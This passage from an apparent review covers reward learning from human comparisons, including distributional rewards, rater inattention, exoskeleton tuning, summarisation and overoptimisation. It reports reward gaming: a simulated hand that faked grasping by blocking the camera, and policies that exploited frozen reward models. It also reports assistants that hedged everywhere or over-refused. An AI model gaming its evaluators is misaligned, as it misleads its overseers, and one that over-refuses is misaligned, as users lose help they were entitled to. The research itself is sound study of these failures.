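Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should output a range of possible rewards for each answer, to reflect how its value varies with the hidden context. They call this distributional preference learning. In the simplest version, the reward model gives each answer y a mean μ(y) and a standard deviation s(y), and predicts that people prefer y to y′ with probability

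Φ( (μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²) ).

This can fit the example with three answers. Let A have a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 100, and let B and C have means of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula then gives A about a 55% chance against each of the others, and B a near-certain win over C. A's huge standard deviation shows that it is the answer people disagree about. A developer who wants to follow the majority can compare the means and choose A, while a cautious developer can compare a low percentile of each distribution and choose B.

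Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset from Anthropic in which workers judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not record which standard a worker had used. When they trained on one half at a time, the text of the conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in reward for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they trained on both halves together, it accounted for only 53%, and from this drop the method could detect that something was missing from the data.

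The next test used jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional version did so for 32% when answers were scored by the average of its distribution, and for 13% when they were scored by the lowest 1%. The improvement therefore came from scoring cautiously, which the distribution made possible. The distributional model's accuracy on harmless requests was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

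The same caution would do harm in the college case. Some users value the grant information and others find it a nuisance at worst, so a system that scores answers only by the low end of the distribution would leave it out. The distribution also does not show who likes an answer or why, so a developer who sees a wide spread still has to find the missing fact.

Comparisons also cannot determine the absolute size of the spread in rewards. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. To set the scale, they add two yes-or-no judgements of each answer on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes the first with a probability of 84% and the second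 with a probability of 50%. If its reward follows a normal distribution, the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation about 1. In their experiments with real datasets, these labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so it is still unclear how well people would supply them.

### Rewards in different contexts

Each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore add any number c(x) to the rewards of all answers to prompt x,

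r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x),

without changing a single predicted choice or the training loss. If the best recipe has a reward of 9 and the best advice on a dispute with a landlord has a reward of 4, the comparisons provide no reason to think that the recipe did more good. The numbers could as well be 9 and 400.

The constants that comparisons leave undetermined do not matter for a chatbot that answers whatever the user asks, because adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change which answers are best. They do matter when a system can influence which situation comes next, as in the earlier example of an assistant that steers its user from the dispute towards recipes, because the total reward over a month then depends on them.

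It also matters when developers use a reward model to pick training data from a pool of answers to many prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used each of six reward models to select the top 30% of 1,512 answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then subtracted the average score of other answers to the same prompt from each score, which preserves the ranking within every prompt, and selected the top 30% again. The average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

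The reward models did better here than the mathematics would suggest. Three of the six had learned from comparisons, and their scores still carried useful information about which prompts had received good answers. This may be because a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns about clear writing on one prompt raises its scores on others. But nothing in the training guarantees this, and the usual accuracy tests cannot detect when it fails. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained some models to match the average human rating for each prompt. The larger of these selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by a model without that target, although it was slightly less accurate at ranking answers within a prompt (75.3% against 76.1%).

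Ratings are one remedy, and comparing answers to different prompts is another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows such comparisons. But people would then have to decide, for example, whether a curry recipe is better than a letter to a landlord, which makes little sense unless they have some purpose in mind.

Comparing answers only within a prompt gives up the common zero point, but it protects against one kind of bias. For example, raters may mark every answer about tax harshly because the subject bores them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee and Kim, 2026) shows that taking differences within a context cancels any disturbance that affects all its answers equally. When such disturbances are small, however, direct ratings can give more precise estimates.

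### Inattention and habit

The Bradley-Terry model treats a weak majority as a sign that two answers are nearly equal in value. Xing considers another possibility, that people did not notice the difference. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first answer is

η + β·Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought. The attention β determines how much of this difference affects the choice, and here has nothing to do with the β of the closeness penalty. The default η covers habits such as picking the longer answer or the one on the left. A choice rate of 73% corresponds to log odds of 1, which very different situations can produce.

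| Situation | True difference Δ | Attention β | Default η | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer is slightly better, and people see it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| The first answer is much better, but few people notice | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| The first answer is worse, but its length appeals to people | −1 | 1 | 2 | 73% |

The first and last rows would require opposite rewards. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice rates exactly. If there are no defaults, the choices reveal which answer is better, but they can't separate the size of the difference from the level of attention. More comparisons make the 73% estimate more precise but don't rule out any of the three rows.

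An even split is therefore ambiguous, because the two answers may be equally good or one may contain an error that the raters missed. Suppose a fluent answer about medication gives the wrong dose, and a plainer one gives the right dose. If checking the dose takes ten minutes and raters spend two, they may split evenly, and the reward model will learn to score the two answers equally.

More labels help as long as the difference between two answers has some effect on people's choices, but the number needed rises steeply as that effect weakens. Suppose the true difference is either 1 or −1 and there are no defaults. By Xing's bound, deciding which answer is better with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels at an attention of 1, takes at least 325 at an attention of 0.1, and is impossible with any number of labels at an attention of 0.

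Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C is the worst. People prefer A to B and A to C only 60% of the time, because A's advantages are subtle. They prefer B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious. The average win rates are 60% for A, 64% for B and 26% for C, so the fitted reward function ranks B first.

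The loop test can catch a case like this, but it misses a bias that raters apply consistently. If raters give each answer a fixed bonus for brevity, their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and the learned reward is the true value plus the bonus. So a good fit doesn't prove that the reward reflects what people would value on reflection. To separate the true value from the bonus, developers have to change how people judge, for example by giving them more time or pointing out a possible error, and see whether their choices change.

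### Strength of preference

A comparison records which answer won but not how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this can make it impossible to choose the better policy. Suppose two policies differ on only two prompts. The first policy gives better medical advice, and the second writes a better birthday message. Everyone agrees which answer to each prompt is better. A developer who cares most about medicine should choose the first policy, and one who cares most about birthday messages should choose the second, but both would record the same comparisons. An algorithm given only those comparisons therefore cannot choose the right policy for both developers.

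Training routinely forces such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 test comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation, the average fell, but the loss ended higher than it started for 27% of the prompts. The algorithm had made some answers worse to improve others, with no information about which mattered more.

The Bradley-Terry model produces a measure of how strong a preference is, because it infers larger differences in reward from more lopsided choices. But nearly everyone will choose a text without a spelling mistake over the same text with one, and nearly everyone will choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so both pairs get about the same difference in reward, although the danger matters more than the spelling mistake. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, so they do not show how lopsided the choice would be.

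Unlike the missing zero point, a wrong scale affects a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time. Whitfill and Slocum show that adding a separate constant to each prompt's rewards never changes which policy is best, but stretching the rewards for only some prompts can. If the medical prompt's rewards are ten times too small, training will give up ten times too much medical accuracy for a better birthday message.

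Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five workers gave more than 25,000 such amounts, and reportedly took 6% to 10% longer over each pair than when they only had to choose. In a small experiment with 401 cases, workers also said which of two policies they preferred overall, where the policies differed on three prompts. Training on the amounts picked the preferred policy 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on the choices alone. In full training on human data, the two methods gave the preferred answer about equally often, at roughly 52% and 51%. Training on the amounts did better on pairs for which people would pay more, and worse on pairs that differed only in style.

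Workers did not actually pay the amounts they named, and people may name larger sums when the money is imaginary. A rich worker may also offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum deal with this by dividing each worker's amounts by their standard deviation, but then a worker who really does care more about everything counts no more than the rest. Their proof that the method works also does not cover how to weigh one person's interests against another's, because they aim to serve a single developer's preferences.

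Developers can also infer how strong a preference is from signals people give without being asked. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses response times, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Some people are faster than others overall, so the method compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one rater. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. Real response times are harder to interpret, since a rater may be slow because the answers are long.

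### Which gaps a narrow task avoids

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind reduces random error, and comparing a wider range of pairs improves connectivity. Neither supplies information that a choice between two answers leaves out, so developers who need that information have to record the context, ask for ratings or amounts, or change the conditions under which people judge.

A narrow task, such as writing the three-sentence summaries for a newsletter, needs less of this extra information. If the newsletter has one editor with a settled idea of its readers, there is no majority and minority to combine, and average win rates agree with what the editor wants. Most of the context is in the article, and in other narrow tasks a sensor can supply it, as when a walking aid measures its user's speed. The missing zero point does no harm because the system produces one summary per article and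 doesn't influence which article comes next. An error in one summary also matters about as much as the same error in another, whereas errors vary far more in importance for an assistant that writes birthday messages and advises on medication.

A shared purpose does not guarantee any of this. The readers who wanted long, short and medium summaries all had the same task, and the reward model still gave its highest score to the length that satisfied them least on average. An editor can remove that disagreement by fixing the length in advance. Inattention is harder to remove, because a summary can misstate a figure from the ninth paragraph and still win the comparison if the rater has read only the first three. The narrow task makes the error easier to find, since the rater has only one article to check it against.

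## Experiments in narrow tasks: games, walking aids and summaries

Experiments can show whether a reward function learned from comparisons works in practice if researchers have something to check it against, as they often do in narrow tasks. A computer game has a score, the wearer of a walking aid can feel whether it helps, and anyone can check a summary against the original text. Researchers have trained systems on comparisons in all of these tasks, mostly with good results, and have found conditions under which the learned reward is no longer a good measure of performance.

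### Simulated robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid each one's programmed reward from the system. Contractors watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better one, called a tie or said they could not tell. They typically answered in three to five seconds. The reward model assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, and the two clips' total rewards were the inputs to the Bradley-Terry model. The policy trained on the current reward model while contractors compared clips of its recent behaviour.

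With 700 comparisons per task, the policies came close to those trained on the true reward in all the robot tasks. To measure the effect of human error, the researchers also had a program answer according to the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task. For a four-legged robot, they worked better than the program's, apparently because the researchers had asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which was a useful intermediate goal. With 1,400 answers from the program, the policies slightly outperformed those trained on the true reward. A possible reason is that the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually comes before success, so the policy received useful signals earlier.

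The Atari games were harder, although contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each. Most policies improved a great deal, but only some matched those trained on the game's score. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human comparisons did better than the one trained on the score. A beginner rarely overtakes a car by accident, so the score gives little guidance at first, whereas contractors rewarded any progress towards the car in front. In Q*bert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by hopping on them, the policy never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips of this game were confusing to judge.

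They also taught behaviours for which nobody had a formula. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips repeatedly, landing upright, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. A driver in the game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by eye.

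The contractors had an easy job partly because the researchers had settled most of the trade-offs in advance, which gave them a single scale for comparing outcomes. For the hopping robot, they judged movement to the right first and considered height only when two clips were about equal on that. For a robot arm reaching towards a target, they ranked staying at a middling distance throughout above being close for part of the clip and far away for the rest. They played each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it, and then judged only what happened in the clip, regardless of how the player had got into that situation, so the clip contained nearly all the context they needed.

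People can misjudge behavior even in a narrow task. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of this work described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. Everyone agreed on the goal, but the judges could not see depth in the picture. OpenAI added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### Continuing to compare during training

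The timing of the comparisons matters as well as their number. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a simple video game version of table tennis, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned from the policy's unskilled early play, so it captured only part of what makes good play.

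*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) examined this problem in nine games. Its policies first learned from recordings of an expert player, because comparisons are of little use until the policy does something worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, comparisons without recordings produced no progress. Policies trained on both recordings and comparisons beat plain imitation of the expert in seven of the nine games after about 1,000 comparisons, and they outplayed people at Pong and Enduro. In most of these runs, a program made the comparisons according to the game's score.

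The researchers then took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new policies against them from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and a third game, Hero, the reward model's scores rose sharply while the game scores collapsed. The reward models failed because the new policies found behaviour that the old ones had never produced. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When comparisons continued during training, judges could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common.

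Human contractors did about as well as the program in most games, but clearly worse in Pong, Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball. They tended to favour clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the policy then got stuck repeating that movement. In Montezuma's Revenge they also marked the player down for dying, although dying doesn't lower the game's score. Judged by the score, this was an error, but a person could reasonably think that staying alive is part of playing well.

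Continued feedback works well in games because a person can see the exploit in a short clip and give a new judgement in seconds. They can't do either for financial advice that only goes wrong after a year.

### Fitting a walking aid to its wearer

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame, strapped to the body, that adds force to the wearer's joints. Different settings suit different people, and tuning the device usually involves long sessions measuring how much energy the wearer uses. Asking wearers which of two settings feels better is easier.

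In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) asked eight healthy adults to compare settings of a hip exoskeleton while walking on a treadmill. Six numbers describe the help the exoskeleton gives during a step. Three set the peak strength, peak time and build-up time of the push that moves the thigh back, and the other three describe the push that moves it forward. The researchers generated 40 random combinations, or profiles. For each comparison, the wearer walked for 20 seconds with one profile, 5 seconds without help and 20 seconds with another profile, and then named the better one. Each person made 12 comparisons, which took about nine minutes of walking, excluding the pauses between them.

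The reward function is a weighted sum of the six features,

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₆f₆,

where each f is a feature of the profile and each w is a weight that the algorithm has to learn. Suppose only the strength and lateness of one push matter, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of 1 and −2. Profile A, with a strength of 0.8 and a lateness of 0.2, has a reward of 0.4. Profile B, with 0.9 and 0.7, has a reward of −0.5. The difference is 0.9, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that this wearer will choose A 71% of the time.

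The weights are unknown at the start, so the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over them and updates it after every answer. Suppose only two pairs of weights are possible, 1 and −2 or −1 and 2, and both are equally likely. Under the first pair, the wearer has a 71% probability of choosing A, and under the second, 29%. If the wearer chooses A, the probability of the first pair rises from 50% to 71%. A second question with the same difference and a matching answer raises it to 86%. The real algorithm handles all six weights by drawing random samples of them, and it uses the current distribution to choose the next two profiles.

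Twelve comparisons are far fewer than the thousands used in the Atari experiments, but the wearer's answers only have to determine six weights and pick one profile. Twelve answers carry at most 12 bits of information, and picking one of 40 profiles takes only about 5.3 bits.

To check the result, Ramella and colleagues altered each person's learned profile and asked the wearer to compare the two versions. They changed the peak strengths by 2 newton-metres and the timings by 7% of the step. Most people chose the learned profile, but the check failed for four of the eight when they altered how long the push took to build up. Wearers may notice the build-up time less once the strength and timing of the peak suit them. The reward function still gives it a weight, because its formula has one for every feature.

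The weighted sum is also a strong assumption. If a little more strength is better, the formula implies that the most strength allowed is best, so it cannot represent a preference for something in the middle. All eight people ended up with a backward push that peaked near the earliest time allowed. They may have liked an early push, as other exoskeleton studies have found, but a weighted sum would tend to pick an extreme even if the best time were slightly inside the range. Ramella and colleagues acknowledge this assumption as a limitation.

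Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, avoided it by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes only that similar settings have similar rewards. Five people made 20 comparisons in each trial, at walking speeds of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 metres per second. Afterwards they chose the learned profile over a random one 90.7% of the time, though less often when the two were similar. A random profile is easier to beat than the slightly altered ones in the study by Ramella and colleagues, so the two checks are not directly comparable.

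Liu and colleagues also measured energy use, which the wearers had not been asked to judge. With the learned profiles, people on the treadmill used 14.5% to 15.4% less energy than when they wore the device switched off. They used 8.6% to 13.0% less than when they walked without it, a comparison that matters more to someone deciding whether to wear one. Outdoors, the saving was only 4.5%. Only two or three of the five people took part in these tests, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results suggest that the wearers' preferences reflected a physical benefit.

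The method suits exoskeletons because the person making the comparisons is also the user, which is true of hardly any chatbot. The user feels the difference within seconds and doesn't have to imagine what somebody else would want.

### Sharing comparisons between walking speeds

The exoskeleton setting that suits a slow walk may not suit a fast one, but learning the setting for each speed from scratch is tiring for the wearer. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, tried a method that also uses the wearer's answers at one speed for other speeds, giving them more weight at closer speeds.

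The method uses a Gaussian process over the settings and the context together. It assumes that the rewards of the same setting in contexts c and c′ have a correlation of

exp( −½ · ((c − c′)/ℓ)² ),

where ℓ determines how fast the correlation falls with distance. With the researchers' simulation value of 0.5, on a scale where the contexts run from 0 to 1, the correlation between the slowest and the middle of three evenly spaced speeds is 0.61. Between the slowest and the fastest it is 0.14.

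Baek and colleagues had six people try 101 settings of an ankle exoskeleton at each of three walking speeds: 1.00, 1.25 and 1.50 metres per second. The participants rated each setting as acceptable, unacceptable or ambiguous, and compared it with the previous one. For each person and speed, the researchers fitted a reference model to all the answers. They then gave each method only five settings per speed and measured how well its predictions correlated with the reference. In a similar study of an elbow exoskeleton, six people, three of them from the ankle study, lifted different weights at different stages of tiredness.

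| Method | Ankle | Elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Learn each context separately | 0.644 | 0.476 |
| Ignore the context | 0.644 | 0.392 |
| Share between nearby contexts | 0.720 | 0.526 |

Sharing helped all six people in each study. Learning the ankle settings separately would have taken about eight tries per speed to match what sharing achieved with five. The reference is a model, so a higher correlation does not prove that the method found what people wanted. But sharing also predicted comparisons outside its training data better than separate learning did.

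The benefit of sharing answers across contexts depends on preferences changing smoothly with the context. Baek and colleagues tested this in simulations by mixing smoothly varying preferences with ones drawn independently for each context. When preferences were fully smooth, sharing raised the average correlation with the true preferences by 0.122 compared with separate learning. With an equal mix, sharing made no difference. With fully independent preferences, it lowered the correlation by 0.123, because the model used answers from one context as evidence about others where they did not apply.

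These studies support Pitis and colleagues' reply that a reward function can take context into account. The context here was a measured speed, so it was easy to tell which contexts were similar, since 1.25 metres per second lies between 1.00 and 1.50. Developers of a general assistant have no such scale for judging how similar a question about a tax return is to one about a quarrel with the neighbours. A language model may learn a measure of similarity from text, but if that measure is wrong, sharing information between contexts could do the same harm as in the simulations. Baek and colleagues expect that suitable context variables may become harder to identify as the range of tasks grows.

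### Summaries that people prefer

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used human comparisons to train a model to summarize posts from Reddit, a discussion site where writers often add a short summary of their own. They kept posts on subjects that most people can understand, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to somebody who will read only the summary. Workers made 64,832 comparisons, and the researchers trained a reward model and then a policy in the usual way.

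People preferred the summaries of a small model trained on human comparisons to the Reddit writers' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate written summaries, the figure was 43%. A medium-sized model trained on comparisons did better still. Its summaries were longer than the writers', which accounted for some of its advantage, but after a correction for length people still preferred them about 65% of the time. Workers who scored summaries from 1 to 7 gave this model's summaries the top score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the Reddit writers' summaries.

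In an earlier project, workers had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor, so this time the researchers gave workers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat and checked their choices throughout. Workers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Summarising a short post is therefore narrow enough for people to apply much the same standard, but they still disagree about a quarter of the time.

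The policy also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it had trained only on Reddit posts. They were nearly as good as those of a model of the same size that had trained on news summaries, despite being about half as long. This is less impressive than it sounds, because workers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary that came with it. The reward model also transferred well, matching workers' choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% agreement among the workers themselves.

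In further tests, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary so that it got wrong who had done what. The reward model preferred the correct version 97.2% of the time. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The model had learned a good deal about the purpose of a summary, along with a bias towards length. That purpose stayed the same in the transfer to news.

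Stiennon and colleagues also varied how far the policy could move from its starting point, using an earlier version of the reward model. People liked the summaries more after light training but less as training continued, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less. When the policy was trained against ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference, quality started to fall sooner and never got as high.

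### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring this decline properly would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used those scores to label which answer in each pair was better, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The prompts covered many kinds of language task, so the results are not specific to summaries.

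The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The true reward then followed the curves

d(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly the errors of the learned reward catch up with it. Here β is not the strength of the closeness penalty.

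Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Picking the best of 16 answers raises the true reward by 0.99, and picking the best of about 1,400 raises it by 1.25, the maximum. With 60,000 answers, the gain falls to 1.16, because the search increasingly finds answers that the reward model scores too highly. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the first curve using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

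Ordinary noise does not explain the decline. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the learned reward is real, so the policy never gets worse. A decline requires larger errors of another kind, such as errors that grow as the answers become stranger.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted choices hardly better than chance, whereas 12 comparisons had been enough to fit six weights for an exoskeleton. The closeness penalty worked like stopping training early and did not increase the true reward that a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. A larger policy reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one, with a similar gap between learned and true reward. When NVIDIA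 trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in 2026, however, larger policies exploited the reward model more, which suggests that the result about policy size does not hold generally.

Direct preference optimisation also suffers from overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to this and related methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality. The curve fitted well, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

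How far a policy can safely go depends on how many comparisons the developers have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the gain in a simplified model, where the rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here s is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the allowed Kullback-Leibler divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are suitable for a given prompt. The closeness limit restricts how much the policy can improve when K is small, but when K is large the comparisons become the constraint, and further optimisation mostly exploits errors in the learned reward.

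Because of the logarithm, each additional comparison helps less than the one before. With p at 0.1 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.1 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 4.7. Aouad and colleagues tested this on chatbot prompts over the same range of M, again with a large reward model in place of people. With noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain achieved. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest reward models, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Stiennon and colleagues had seen diminishing returns with human judges, where each doubling of the data made the reward model only about 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

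The quantity p may link overoptimisation to the breadth of a task. Aouad and colleagues describe it as a rough measure of how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others. Summaries of different Reddit posts have a lot in common, while a recipe and a letter to a landlord have very little. If p falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the limit with 300,000 comparisons falls from 4.7 to 2.9 standard deviations. On this model, a broad assistant would need far more comparisons than a summariser for the same gain. Their experiments did not vary p, so this prediction still needs a test.

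### Limits of the evidence from narrow tasks

The exoskeleton studies involved five, eight and nine healthy adults. Christiano and colleagues' results with human judges came from a single training run per task. The summary study had far more data, but it came from workers whom the researchers had trained to agree with them. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues produced their overoptimisation curves without human judges, so people's changing moods and differing purposes could not affect the curves.

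The sessions were also short. Twenty seconds is enough to notice an awkward push at the hip, but a wearer's body and preferences may adapt over days. Baek and colleagues suspect that preferences shifted even within their study, because people who had felt a strong push at the wrong moment may have come to dislike strong pushes in general. Their data also overstate how consistent people were, because anyone who preferred a setting they had just rated lower had to answer again until the conflict disappeared. Even when the purpose is narrow, people's answers can be unstable, as they are when people judge which of two patients should receive a kidney.

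In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose the goal, such as making the hopping robot go right or keeping a summary faithful and short. A high win rate then shows that the policy learned that goal, or a bias that the judges share. One of the Reddit posts came from a 20-year-old who wanted tips for a first date at the beach. A worker only had to read the post to judge a summary of it, but would also have needed to know what he and his date enjoy to judge an answer.

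## Experiments with general assistants when the context changes

Training on human comparisons also improves general assistants, at least in that people prefer the assistant after training to the one before. It is less clear whether a reward model ranks answers correctly when the best answer to the same request depends on who is asking or why.

### What comparisons achieved on varied requests

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT mainly on prompts that customers typed into a test page for OpenAI's models. Customers asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, in about 46% of these prompts, asked an open question in 12%, asked for ideas in 11%, and asked for a summary in only 4%. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs.

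The contractors then compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the language model it started from, on prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt that showed it how to follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that required the model to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

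The variety of the prompts seems to have mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks such as classification and question answering. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Even a version that had learned only from the contractors' example answers did slightly better than both.

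Contractors judging these varied requests agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, as often as the researchers in the summary study had. A separate group who had produced no training data agreed on 77%. The reward model also predicted new judges' choices nearly as well as those of the contractors whose comparisons it was trained on. When Ouyang and colleagues trained it on four groups of contractors and tested it on a fifth, it predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the training groups. But the contractors had skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear, which removed some of the requests on which people would have disagreed most.

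The contractors also had to guess what the customer wanted, because they could not see where an answer would be used. OpenAI at first asked them to mark potentially harmful outputs, but dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation. An insulting paragraph, for example, does harm in a customer service chat but is useful to somebody building a filter against insults. The 85% therefore shows that contractors liked the answers when judging them out of context, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers served the customers' purposes.

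A general instruction can also suit some requests and not others. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model learned to hedge everywhere because they had told contractors to reward modesty about one's knowledge.

### Helpful and harmless answers

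Different requests can call for opposite kinds of answers. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first during training and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the better reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the worse reply.

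Bai and colleagues measured the conflict by training reward models on 42,000 comparisons and varying the share from each task. A model trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other. For example, a model that has learned to prefer full and willing answers would rank a detailed robbery plan above a refusal.

Mixing the data largely solved the problem. Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons predicted both fairly well, and large models were less sensitive to the balance between them. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model may first identify the kind of request and then apply the matching standard. This is possible because the right standard is usually clear from the request.

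The policy had more trouble than the reward model. Early versions told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Refusing a harmful request or referring the user elsewhere was enough for a high score, and was easier to learn than being helpful. Because workers had picked the worse reply, the data showed what to avoid but gave little guidance on what a very good answer to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly fixed the problem. The failure came at least as much from the question workers were asked as from a conflict between values.

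Training on different tasks did not by itself cause such a conflict. When Bai and colleagues added the comparisons of Reddit summaries from the earlier study, large reward models did as well on both summaries and conversations as models trained on only one of the two. So a single reward function can cover several tasks if the prompt shows which task it is.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers on only about 63% of comparisons. Unlike OpenAI, they had not selected workers for agreement. Workers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but they also often preferred replies with web links that did not work. As the assistant improved, its answers became harder to tell apart, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 74% on the earliest answers to 67% on the latest.

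### Pairs whose better answer depends on the context

Pitis and colleagues built a harder test, in which the prompt alone doesn't show which answer is better, as it would with a request for help with a bank robbery. They took prompts without a single correct answer and had GPT-4 Turbo write two criteria and two good answers for each. The first answer had to be clearly better under one criterion, and the second clearly better under the other. The criteria could not be simple opposites such as "short" and "detailed". GPT-4 Turbo then checked the results, threw out the poor ones, and wrote a scenario for each criterion describing who might be asking and why.

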